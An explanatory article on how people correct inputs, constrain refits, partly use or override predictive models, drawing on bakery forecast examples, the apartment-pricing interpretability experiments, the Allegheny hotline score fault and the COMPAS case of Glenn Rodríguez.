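# Correcting, constraining and partly using a model: how people work with models they can inspect

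## What can a person do with a model besides accept or reject its answer?

A predictive model takes facts about a case and returns a decision or an estimate, such as a shop's sales tomorrow or the chance that a borrower will default. Developers usually choose only the model's general form, and a fitting algorithm sets the details so that its answers come close to what happened in past cases. A person often looks at the answer before anyone acts on it. A person and a model that together produce one answer or decision are called a human-machine team.

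The simplest way for a person to work with a model is to see its answer and either accept it or keep their own. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) call this reliance in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. They contrast it with arrangements in which the person and the model exchange information and can reach an answer that neither proposed at the start. Whether a person can reach such an answer depends on how much of the model they can see and change.

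A person who can see how a model reaches its output can intervene at any stage. They can correct an input, which is a value that somebody typed in or a sensor recorded. They can change the assumptions that the model learned from past data and uses to combine the inputs. These can be weights (numbers that multiply the inputs), if-then rules, or thresholds (cut-offs above which the answer changes). Many models also compute intermediate values, which a person can overwrite. This is called a concept intervention when the value stands for a named concept. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), such interventions did far more for the accuracy of the concepts than for that of the final answers. A person can also keep just one piece of the output.

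A black box gives people far fewer options besides accepting or rejecting its answer. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term for a model that is either too complicated for any human to understand or proprietary, with its formula hidden from outsiders.

### A bakery forecast

The easiest kind of model to step into is an additive model, whose output is a sum of separate contributions, one for each input or small group of inputs. Take an invented bakery that wants to know how many loaves it will sell on Saturday:

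200 (baseline) + 40 (weekend effect) + 60 (promotion effect) = 300 loaves

Real additive models are longer but look much the same. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) includes one that predicts loan default from 11 features. Each feature gives a score, and the sum of the scores converts to a risk. The model gets about 72% of test cases right, about the same as the boosted decision trees and eight-layer neural network tested on the same data. In an example closer to the bakery, Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, used an additive model to forecast sales of Walmart food products. For Memorial Day 2016, the model started from a general level of 72 units, subtracted 28.4 for the time of year and 16.5 because it was a Monday, and added 43.1 for the holiday, giving a forecast of about 70.

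Suppose the bakery has cancelled the promotion, but the model's promotion input is still "yes". The baker changes it to "no", reruns the model and gets 240. This is input correction, which means replacing a wrong value and rerunning the unchanged model. It requires visible inputs and a model that the person can rerun, so a black box with a complete list of its inputs would do. The additive display also shows the size of the mistake (60 loaves) before the baker changes anything.

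Wrong inputs are not a rare nuisance, at least when people enter a lot of them by hand. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, and which can need more than 130 factors. If typing errors occur at a rate of 1% per factor, Rudin points out, more than half of all surveys contain at least one. (With exactly 130 factors and independent errors the figure is 73%.)

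The second action is a constrained rerun, which means refitting or reselecting a model so that it obeys a condition the person has set. Suppose the promotion is back in the forecast, but a supermarket across the road has started opening on Saturdays, and the baker is confident that a weekend now adds 20 loaves at most. The baker could change the weekend effect from 40 to 20 by hand, which gives a forecast of 280. In a constrained rerun, the baker instead caps the effect at 20 and has the fitting algorithm estimate everything else again under that cap. The refitted model has a baseline of 205, so the forecast is 205 + 20 + 60 = 285.

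The extra five loaves come from the old data. Leave promotions aside and say that weekdays used to sell 200 loaves and weekend days 240. With the weekend effect held at 20, the algorithm needs a single baseline that suits five days at 200 and two days at 240 − 20 = 220. The value with the smallest squared error is the average of those seven numbers, 205 and a bit. In the general form that Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, give, the fitting algorithm solves

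$$\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \text{Loss}(f, z_i) + C \cdot \text{Penalty}(f) \quad \text{subject to } \text{Constraint}(f)$$

where $f$ is a candidate model, the $z_i$ are the $n$ past cases, and $C$ sets how much accuracy to trade for a model that people can follow. The baker's cap goes into the constraint. One consequence is easy to miss: the forecast for a plain Tuesday has also gone up to 205, though the baker had no quarrel with Tuesdays.

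Unlike an input correction, a constrained rerun needs the past data, the fitting algorithm and someone who can turn "weekends aren't what they were" into a condition the algorithm can use. Each new condition requires setting up and solving another optimisation problem, a difficulty that Rudin and colleagues call the interaction bottleneck. They propose computing the Rashomon set (all models of a given kind whose error on the data is close to the lowest achievable) in advance and letting the person pick from it.

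The third action is partial use: relying on one component of the output and supplying or discarding the rest. Suppose the baker trusts only the baseline of 200 loaves, because roadworks will close the street this Saturday and the shop has never run this kind of promotion. The baker also has a firm wedding order for 50 loaves. They keep the baseline, drop the other two terms and add the 50, for a forecast of 250.

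A person can use one component of a model without rerunning it, but only if that component is meaningful by itself. The baseline is meaningful if it stands for sales on an ordinary weekday without a promotion, but the weekend and promotion terms might not be. If the bakery had run a promotion every weekend and never on a weekday, the data would determine only the total of those two terms, 100. A split of 70 and 30 would fit as well as 40 and 60, so a baker who kept just one of the terms would be keeping an arbitrary number and couldn't tell that from the display.

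### Overrides and private information

An override replaces the model's final answer without changing anything inside the model. For example, the baker hears that the promotion is off and changes the model's answer from 300 to 220.

Letting users override a model's prediction is the usual design. *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (2023) lists it as a standard pattern, commonly a button for overwriting or relabeling the prediction. The button is useful because training data are often sparse early on and the model is certain to make some wrong predictions. A system that users can correct can also go into use sooner. Overriding works with any model because it doesn't require access to the model's internals.

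Replacing the model's answer discards its calculation along with its error. In the cancelled-promotion case, only one term was wrong. The other two, which came to 240 loaves, were sound. Typing 220 replaced all three with a hunch, including the two that the model had estimated from years of sales. The hunch may be good, but nobody looking at it later can tell whether the baker took off 80 for the promotion, or 60 for the promotion and 20 for the weather.

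Private information, meaning relevant facts that the person has and the model does not, makes these actions worth the trouble. The classic example, which Feddersen retells, is the psychologist Paul Meehl's broken leg. However accurate a model of cinema attendance is on average, anyone who knows that a particular person has just broken a leg can predict better than the model whether that person will go. But the fact must really be missing from the model. If the wedding order comes from a hotel that orders 50 loaves every Saturday, those loaves are already in the sales history, and forecasters call adding them again double counting. A visible list of inputs helps the person check for this, though it won't settle every case.

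People who override a model tend to use their private information badly. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants predicted demand for 20 products after seeing an algorithm's predictions. They tended to average their own number with the algorithm's, using about the same weights whether or not they had valuable information of their own. Suppose a baker always splits the difference. On the day the promotion is cancelled, the baker guesses 240, the model predicts 300, and the resulting forecast of 270 is too close to the model's. On a day with no news, the same habit moves a sound forecast towards a hunch. In the experiment, this habit raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, feature transparency reduced error by 25%, even where the algorithm itself was a black box. A third experiment steered people into using only their private information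 when they departed from the algorithm, which reduced error by 34%.

That last instruction is close to the baker's "+50". *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* makes a theoretical case for asking people this kind of question. They would say how far the algorithm should move its forecast to allow for what they know and it doesn't use, rather than give a whole forecast. The proof depends on random error in human judgement. A baker who is unsure about the wedding order might be out by 10 loaves, but might be out by 50 if asked for the whole of Saturday's sales.

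### Augmentation and synergy

Whether a person and a model do well as a team depends on what one compares the team with. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) separate two standards. Augmentation means that the team does better than the person alone, while synergy means that it does better than both the person alone and the model alone. Ferrario and colleagues call synergy complementarity and define it as the team having a lower loss on a set of cases than either the person or the model alone.

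Vaccaro and colleagues describe two tasks from a single experiment that show the difference between augmentation and synergy. When sorting fake hotel reviews from real ones, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the team 69%. The team beat people alone by 14 points, which is augmentation, but using the AI alone would have been more accurate. When classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%, which is synergy because the team beat both. The interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy were the same in both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the model are also better at judging when to rely on it.

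Synergy is the harder test, as a simple example shows. Suppose the model gets 80 of 100 questions right and the person gets 70. Both are right on 60, only the model on 20, only the person on 10, and neither on the last 10. If the team must choose one of the two answers, its score depends on the 30 questions where exactly one of them is right. Tossing a coin would win 15 of these on average, for a total of 75, so the team can beat the person without any skill at telling good advice from bad. To beat the model, it has to choose correctly on more than 20 of the 30. A person who chooses correctly six times in ten has useful judgement, but the team would still score only 78, below the model's 80.

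Even perfect choosing gets at most 90 questions right, because none of the available answers to the last 10 is right. Correcting an input or changing an assumption can produce a right answer. This seems to me the best reason to care about the three actions, given that two meta-analyses, the 2024 one and Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, find augmentation on average but no synergy.

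### Why people expected inspection to help

The hope that inspection would produce synergy comes largely from the literature on interpretable models, which are models whose form developers restrict so that people can follow them. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions often depend on facts outside the database, and that with a black box it is very hard to work out how much such a fact should change the score. For example, COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to combine that with the score themselves. Some judges may not know that it is missing, but with a transparent model they would see it. Rudin and colleagues add in their 2021 survey that interpretable models are easier to troubleshoot, and that such a model permits "a decision of trust, rather than trust itself", which means people can also decide not to trust it.

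These are arguments about what inspection makes possible. The closest thing to an empirical result is Rudin's account of a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, while being able to interpret the results and reprocess the data brought significant improvements. But the people interpreting the results were data scientists rebuilding a dataset, and their situation was quite different from that of a baker with one forecast and a phone call from the supplier.

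Varshney, Khanduri and colleagues (2018), in *Why Interpretability in Machine Learning?*, treat the team as two sensors in a row. The model compares its evidence for two classes and sends the person a message with $k$ possible levels, which the person combines with separate evidence. A black box has $k = 2$, a yes or no, and an interpretable model has $k > 2$. They prove that the team has a lower probability of error when $k > 2$. Intuitively, a bare "yes" doesn't distinguish "barely yes" from "certainly yes", and a person with moderately strong evidence for "no" should overturn only the first.

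The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. The two sets of evidence must be independent once the true class is fixed, and data are unlimited, so interpretable and black-box models are equally accurate. Varshney and colleagues acknowledge that a black box that reports a confidence score would count as interpretable. Most important for synergy, the person in the theorem combines the evidence perfectly. Such a person can never do worse than they would by copying the message, but the hotel-review participants clearly could.

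Feddersen tested a display much like the bakery one with real users. He asked 240 online workers, selected for having or wanting jobs in management or sales, to review 14-day forecasts for three food products. One group saw only the forecast. Another saw it broken into level, yearly, weekly and event effects. A third could also redraw the level and the yearly and weekly effects by hand. Seeing the components reduced the amount and variance of harmful adjustments, but the group that could edit them made the most harmful adjustments. Users were most satisfied with the version that showed only the forecast. Feddersen suspects that the components overwhelmed people without proper training in them. The task as he describes it also gave participants no news from outside the sales history, such as a cancelled promotion or a wedding order. Because the bonus paid only for improving on the model, participants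 had an incentive to change the forecast even though, as far as one can tell, they had no private information to improve it with.

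## Do people notice when a model is working from wrong or unusual inputs?

The baker who cancelled the promotion knew which input to check, but people reviewing a model's output usually have no such hint and must notice a problem before they can correct it. An input may be wrong, like the "yes" for a promotion that will not happen, or the inputs may all be right but the case so unusual that the model's formula no longer fits it. Retyping the inputs would not help in the second case. To find out how often people notice either problem, researchers need cases where they know the model is wrong and the person has not been told.

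### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, built such cases on purpose. They ran four experiments with 3,800 online workers and registered their hypotheses before each one. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear regression model. They all saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, the floor area and the distance to the subway. Depending on the condition, the model used either all eight facts or just two (bathrooms and floor area), and participants saw either its formula or a black box. After rounding to the nearest $100,000, the two models gave the same prediction for every apartment but one, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

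In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments, learning the true price after each, and then worked through twelve more. About a fifth of them had no model. The others guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The two-feature model can't allow for this, because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. For an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, it gives:

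−260,000 (adjustment) + 1,050,000 (three bathrooms) + 726,000 (floor area) = $1,516,000

The formula would price the same one-bedroom apartment at $816,000 if it had one bathroom, so it adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. The researchers invented this apartment, so it has no true price. The other unusual apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. The two-feature model overpriced it by $541,000, or 83%, and the eight-feature model by about $451,000, or 69%.

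On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the formula corrected the model less than people with a black box did (p = 0.003, so chance alone would rarely produce such a gap). Judging from the paper's variance table, their estimates were about $37,000 closer to the model's price, a small difference given that this price is probably hundreds of thousands of dollars too high. A second experiment, with 750 people and all prices divided by ten, found the gap again, at about $7,000 on a $152,000 apartment.

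The result for the two-bathroom apartment was less clear. People who saw the formula estimated its price less accurately, but their estimates were not significantly closer to the model's prediction. This is odd, because any estimate between the model's prediction and the true price becomes less accurate as it moves closer to the prediction.

Having any model also made people's price estimates for that apartment less accurate. People with a model came closer to the true price than the model did, but people without one came closest. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect anchoring, where a number on the screen pulls later estimates towards it. On the ten ordinary apartments, the model made people's estimates more accurate, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions.

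### Information overload

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that a visible formula makes a glaring mistake harder to correct because it causes information overload. In their account, the numbers in the formula take up attention that people would otherwise give to the apartment, so they miss its odd layout. Anchoring could also have contributed, because participants entered their own estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. People who could see the two-feature formula guessed that prediction well, so the number on their screen was too high. People with a black box guessed lower, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout.

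The third and fourth experiments help separate the two explanations. In the third, 1,000 new participants priced all twelve apartments before they saw the model, and the difference between the formula and the black box disappeared. This fits the overload explanation, since participants had already looked at each apartment without a formula beside it. But their own first estimates also gave them a different anchor.

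The fourth experiment, with 800 participants and only the two-feature model, dropped the guessing step. The gap between the formula and the black box reappeared, so anchoring on the guess cannot fully explain it. Half of the participants also saw a red message saying that the apartment had "an unusual combination of # Bedrooms and # Bathrooms" and asking them to take this into account. The message moved estimates further from the model's inflated price. Among participants who saw it, estimates no longer differed significantly between the formula and the black box, either for the three-bathroom apartment (p = 0.996) or for an even more unusual one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet (p = 0.10).

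This is good evidence that people had failed to notice the layout. It is weaker evidence that too much information was the reason, because a message that names the problem should help whatever the reason they missed it. If too much information were the reason, a formula with eight features should also do more harm than one with two. But the number of features made no clear difference on the three-bathroom apartment, and the two-feature formula has only three terms to take in. Simple persuasion doesn't explain the result well either, because people persuaded by the formula would also have followed the model more closely on ordinary apartments, and they did not.

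People may also focus on the terms a formula includes. The flaw here is a missing term that would make extra bathrooms worth less in a one-bedroom apartment, and a list of the terms that are present does not reveal it. Similarly, in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people judging flawed written chains of reasoning found omissions the hardest errors to detect, perhaps because readers fill in a missing step themselves. They were also less likely to detect errors when they agreed with the model's verdict and trusted it more.

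The red message depended on the researchers knowing which apartments were unusual. In a working system, software would have to identify them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases, and Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested a similar approach in *Beyond Predictions*. Their 272 participants predicted whether people earned more than $80,000 a year, most of them with help from a model that was right 80% of the time. With each prediction, one group saw the model's accuracy on similar people, which a second model had worked out from the first model's past mistakes. Another group saw the model's confidence in each prediction. Both groups became better at telling when to trust the model, and the group shown accuracy figures improved slightly more.

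Such warnings can be wrong, however. The second model correctly judged whether the first had erred only 66% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Behzad and colleagues also chose the test cases so that half of the wrong predictions came with a reassuring number.

### A fault in the Allegheny hotline's score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. For each report, or referral, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the family, which means sending someone to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave its workers a risk score, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, and later discovered that a technical fault had given it wrong inputs. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study what workers do when a score is wrong.

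The score comes from two models that use county records on everyone in the referral. For each child, one model estimates the chance of a placement outside the home and the other the chance of another referral. The tool converts each probability to a whole number from 1 to 20, according to which twentieth of cases it falls in. Workers see only the highest number:

$$S = \max_{i}\ \max(P_i, R_i)$$

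where $P_i$ and $R_i$ are the placement and re-referral scores of child $i$. Take an invented family in which one child scores 12 for placement and 9 for re-referral, and the other scores 17 and 15. The worker sees 17. If a fault cuts the first child's 12 to 4, the worker still sees 17. If it cuts the second child's 17 to 6, the worker sees 15, which looks like any other 15. A placement score of 18 or more for any child also triggers a "mandatory screen-in" label, and the worker then needs a supervisor's approval to screen the family out.

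The fault was in database queries that returned zero for some counts and yes-or-no indicators, so a family with a long history could look like one with none. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores that workers had seen with scores recalculated afterwards and found that most were equal or close. They excluded referrals without a score and those where workers had no decision to make because the law required an investigation or one was already open. This left 11,802 referrals, covering 27,575 records of individual children.

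Workers treated referrals with the same displayed score differently, so they were not simply following the number. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose risk the score understated and about 30% of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since more than half of the understated referrals they screened in within this range led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other referrals they screened in. Overstated scores showed no such clear pattern except at the top of the scale, where workers screened in 66% of all referrals that carried the mandatory label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake.

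Researchers describe two opposite ways of misusing a model. Automation bias means following a model's recommendation even when available information shows that the recommendation is wrong. It can cause errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where a person acts on a false alarm. Algorithm aversion means ignoring a model's recommendations after seeing that it can make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than the person.

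The hotline workers used the tool but did not always follow it. After its introduction, the screen-in rate for referrals that deserved the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%. The workers also avoided many of the omissions that would have resulted from following the understated scores.

It is less clear whether they avoided errors of commission. In a later paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found only 41 mistaken labels among 10,946 referrals. With so few cases, a 95% interval around a rate of 57% would run from about 42% to 72%, so the drop from 66% could be chance. Their regression suggests that a mistaken label made workers more likely to screen a family in than they would have been without it, though this estimate is also uncertain (p = 0.02, against a threshold of 0.01).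 Both findings can hold, because a false label may push workers towards an investigation, but less strongly than a true label that reflects real risk.

Later work also suggests that the label matters. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found that the tool narrowed the gap between screen-in rates for Black and White children by 3.3 percentage points. The change came mainly from high-risk referrals, where investigation is usually the default. (Vaithianathan also led the development of similar tools elsewhere.)

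### Did the workers recognise an error?

Workers could have done all this without noticing the fault. The tool displayed a score without its inputs or reasons, so they could not see the false zeros. They did have the call itself and the correct records in the county's data system. A worker who read there about earlier neglect could decide to investigate without suspecting that the score was wrong. The workers were also overriding the score rather than correcting it, since nobody replaced the zeros and ran the models again.

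The 2022 analysis suggests that workers were responding to other facts. If they had only been correcting for the fault, they would have screened in understated referrals about as often as correctly scored referrals with the same true score, but the odds of screening in the understated ones were about 1.7 times as high. The fault did not affect referrals at random, and the families whose risk it understated seem to have been in more trouble than even their true scores indicated. Among screened-in referrals, the odds that the county offered services or reopened a case were about 2.8 times as high for the understated ones.

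Some scores differed because the record had changed after the call, for example when a different adult became the suspected perpetrator. These changes may add to the pattern, because an investigation could lead to one and make a screened-in referral's original score look too low afterwards. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the score much less than the false zeros did.

Other research on child-welfare workers also shows them considering more than the score. In GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the Allegheny tool, a worker says that a prison term from ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The record was correct, but the worker thought it was irrelevant.

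*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in another county, covering 4,681 cases. Teams' discussion notes suggest that access to the score shifted their attention to things it left out, such as family structure and recent changes in circumstances. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. A bare number may have left teams in that trial more attention for other information, whereas the apartment formula seems to have taken up people's attention.

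Workers can also sense that a tool is unreliable without being able to say what is wrong. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), later research on the Allegheny hotline found that call screeners had received minimal information about how the tool worked. They considered it unreliable because it behaved in unexpected ways, and they played a kind of game together to learn more about it. Workers can override a tool on that sort of suspicion, but to correct an input they would need to know which one was wrong.

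### Why the two studies differ

People seem poor at correcting a model in the apartment experiments and good at it in the hotline data, partly because the researchers made different comparisons. In both settings, people moved some of the way from a bad number to a better answer. The apartment experiments also compared two randomly assigned displays, while Allegheny had only one display, which never showed the inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a fuller display might have helped workers catch the false zeros, or might have led them to trust the list and stop consulting the original records.

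The two groups also differed, probably most importantly in their access to the raw records. The apartment participants had eight facts and nothing to check them against. The hotline workers had a caller's account and a separate data system, so they could reach a judgement that did not depend on the tool's inputs. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States, many of whom said they check generative AI output in a similar way, for example against other online resources. Their answers don't show how many mistakes they catch.

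Many hotline workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who started afterwards would do as well. Outcome feedback (telling people the correct answer after each case) is unlikely to explain the earlier workers' skill because, as Rittenhouse and colleagues point out, screeners did not learn how their cases turned out.

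The order in which people work may matter too. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe screeners reviewing the allegations and the family's history before running the tool. This resembles the third apartment experiment, in which people made their own estimates first and showing them the formula did no detectable harm.

The effects of time and stakes are harder to judge. The apartment participants received a flat payment of $1 to $2.50 regardless of accuracy, while a hotline worker's mistake can leave a child in danger. Earlier studies reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues link automation bias to time pressure and complex tasks, and find less of it when people have to answer for their decisions. But hotline workers can be under time pressure too. Grimon and Mills describe social workers deciding within minutes which families to investigate.

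A small experiment suggests that ordinary people can find mistakes in a model they can inspect under better conditions. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave 42 people an additive model of bicycle rentals, deliberately made worse by training it on too little data. Its plots contained implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong winds. Participants knew that the model was imperfect and could earn a bonus for accuracy. They practised on 16 cases with outcome feedback, and the model was badly wrong on half of them. On new cases without feedback, their average error was 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model.

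Kruschel and colleagues asked participants to choose the range of an input where the model was most wrong. After a session that took 74 minutes on average, participants chose correctly 33% of the time, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. All of them saw the plots, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of seeing inside the model from the effects of practice or common sense about cycling.

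### What people do after they notice

Experts do not reliably notice errors either. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and checked the ratings of an AI judge made up of three language-model agents. The researchers planted errors in the AI's output. Experts detected 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of the largest, which were four points off.

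The experts also rarely changed their own ratings, whether or not the AI was right. Keeping their ratings was sensible when the AI's output contained a planted error, but when the output was correct, it meant missing a chance to improve. Experts usefully adopted the AI's view in only 16% of those cases.

Noticing an error can even lead people to reject a correct answer. Concept bottleneck models first predict named concepts and then compute an answer from them. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) analyzes responses to bird photographs for which the model's final answer was right but some of the displayed concepts could be wrong. Each additional wrong concept cut participants' odds of classifying the bird correctly by 28% when they could not change the concepts, but made almost no difference when they could replace the wrong ones.

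The analysis was exploratory, no photograph had more than two wrong concepts, and the difference between the two groups was only just significant (p = 0.042). If the difference holds up, letting people correct an intermediate value also makes them less likely to reject the rest of the model's output. People who notice a wrong concept but can't fix it may discard a sound answer along with it.

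## What happens when a person corrects an input and runs the model again?

A person who has spotted a wrong input still has to work out what else it affected. Take an invented defendant whose file lists four prior offences. Three of them belong to someone else with the same name, so the true number is one. The court uses a logistic regression, which is an additive model for yes-or-no outcomes. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

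$$\ln\frac{r}{1-r} = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_kx_k$$

Here $r$ is the risk of another arrest, $b$ is a baseline, the $x$'s are the inputs and the $w$'s are their weights. The left-hand side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that the arrest happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If someone changes input $j$ by $\Delta$ and leaves the other inputs alone, the log-odds change by $w_j\Delta$.

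Suppose the model gives this defendant a risk of 60%, and the weight is 0.7 per prior offence. A risk of 60% is a log-odds of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. Going from four offences to one takes off 3 × 0.7 = 2.1, which leaves −1.695, so the new risk is

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + e^{1.695}} \approx 15.5\%$$

A lawyer with the list of weights could do this calculation on paper, using only the old risk, the input's weight and the size of the error. Without the list, the lawyer would need someone to rerun the model.

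The same correction can change defendants' predicted risk by very different amounts. It would lower a 95% risk to about 70%, and a 10% risk to about 1%. If the court detains everyone above 50%, the correction would change the decision for a defendant at 60%, but not for one at 95% or 10%.

In some additive models, an input contributes through a curve, so correcting it changes the output by the difference between two points on that curve. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) tried to reconstruct such a curve for COMPAS, a proprietary risk score, from public records in Broward County, Florida. They estimated that the general score falls by 0.056 points per year of age up to about 33, and by 0.021 per year after about 50, though they could not verify the curve because the formula is secret. On this estimate, correcting someone's age from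 30 to 25 would add 0.28 points, but correcting it from 60 to 55 would add about 0.1. COMPAS then converts the raw score to a whole number from 1 to 10 by comparison with the local population, so a correction can change the raw score without changing the displayed number.

### Tracing what else depends on the value

Models often use one recorded fact several times. Suppose the invented model also has a yes-or-no input for "three or more prior offences", with a weight of 0.5. The software calculated this input from the count when a clerk opened the file. If the clerk now edits only the count, the risk comes out at 15.5%. Changing the second input to "no" takes off another 0.5 and lowers the risk to 10%. Until then, the model is scoring a person who has both one prior offence and three or more, a combination that no correct past record could contain.

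Something similar could happen with COMPAS. Its documentation describes a score that adds up two ages (now and at first arrest) and several subscales, each combining a group of questionnaire answers. Deleting an arrest that belonged to someone else might change both the subscale for past violence and the age at first arrest.

It is safest to correct the original record and let the software recompute everything from it, rather than overwrite the model's inputs one by one. But the person has to know where the error entered. In the Allegheny fault, the error was in the database queries, not in the records, so editing a record would not have fixed it.

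After the rerun, the person should compare the change in the answer with the change they expected. If the model's weights are visible, they can calculate the expected change beforehand. If they expected the log-odds to fall by 2.1 but the actual drop is 2.6, either an input derived from the corrected one also changed or somebody changed the model between runs.

### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

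Finding an error and proving that it matters may not be enough to get it corrected. *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017), by Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society of New York City, describes one such case. Glenn Rodríguez was sixteen when police arrested him for his part in an armed robbery that left a car dealership employee dead. Twenty-six years later, he had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction in prison. The parole board turned him down in July 2016, and one of its main concerns was his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct.

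New York's version of COMPAS had two inputs on misconduct, the official disciplinary record and question 19. Question 19 asked the staff member filling in the form, "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?" For Rodríguez, the answer was "yes".

Rodríguez did not have the model's weights and could not rerun it, but other prisoners he knew showed him their results. One man's form matched his own except for question 19. Another man had a "yes" on that question until staff reassessed him and changed only that answer. His score fell from 8 to 1, which moved him from high risk to low under the bands given in Stanford Rewired's *Data and Discretion*.

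This was an ingenious substitute for a rerun, because the formula stayed the same and only one input changed. But the rerun was another man's, and even if question 19 moves everyone's raw score by the same amount, someone with other answers that raised his score might have dropped only to a 4 or a 5.

Rodríguez complained in writing, and the prison's rehabilitation coordinator agreed that the answer should change and that the old assessment should not go before the parole board again. But nobody produced a new one. He filed a formal grievance, and in January 2017 he returned to the board with the same score. This time the board granted him parole.

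In her shorter account, *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (The New York Times, 2017), Wexler writes that he could not get the score fixed because the weights were secret. Without them, he could not explain how the error had affected it or persuade anyone to correct it. In her longer account, he had persuaded the coordinator, but the correction failed at what should have been the easiest step, changing one answer and running the form again.

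It is hard to know how much the score harmed him. The board released him with the score unchanged. Heller, Green and colleagues (2021) found in *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* that New York's commissioners also turned down people with low COMPAS scores. The original crime was at least part of the reason for a denial in 90% of the interviews they sampled. A wrong input could do more damage in Louisiana, where, according to ProPublica, a law gives much of the parole board's power to a risk score called TIGER.

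Question 19 also asked for an opinion. A court file could correct the "incorrect criminal history data" that Rudin and colleagues cite from Wexler's reporting, but it couldn't settle whether a prisoner "appears" to have notable issues. Rodríguez had a strong case because his recent record was so clean, but a prisoner with two minor infractions might have argued about the answer indefinitely.

### Does secrecy prevent correction?

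Rudin, Wang and Coker argue that errors in COMPAS are hard to find because the questionnaire is long, and hard to contest because outsiders cannot check the calculation for any individual. They searched the Broward County records for people whose scores looked too low for their histories. One person with 22 arrests and 40 charges had the lowest possible score for violence. A typing error or a formula that gives little weight to past crimes could explain this, but the researchers could not tell which without the formula.

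The developer, Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, disputes parts of this. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to an earlier article by other researchers, the company says that the risk assessment uses six inputs, not 137, and that most of the 137 questionnaire items measure a person's needs. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, accept that the violence score depends on at most 26 of the items. The company is probably counting each subscale as one input, although the published formula for the violence score has only five terms. Someone looking for typing errors would still have to check the items behind each subscale.

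Northpointe also objected that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. When the researchers redid part of the analysis with arrests, the link between criminal history and the general score became somewhat clearer, so using the wrong input may have contributed to the puzzle. Northpointe also said that the formula in its practitioners' guide, which gives age a single weight, was informal. Anyone who used it to calculate the effect of a wrong age could have got the wrong answer.

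In the reply most relevant to input correction, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, representing Northpointe, wrote that every agency using these tools already has "full access to all risk variables, logic, scoring processes". Rudin and colleagues answer that the agency is not the person being scored. In the Wisconsin case they cite, defendants received only a notice that the calculation was proprietary.

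If Jackson and Mendoza are right about the agencies, New York's prison system had everything it needed to rerun Rodríguez's form. Secrecy then explains why he had to collect other prisoners' scores to show that question 19 mattered, but it does not explain well what happened after the coordinator agreed with him. To get inputs corrected, people would mostly need a right to see their own inputs and demand a rerun. Visible weights would help them decide which errors are worth contesting.

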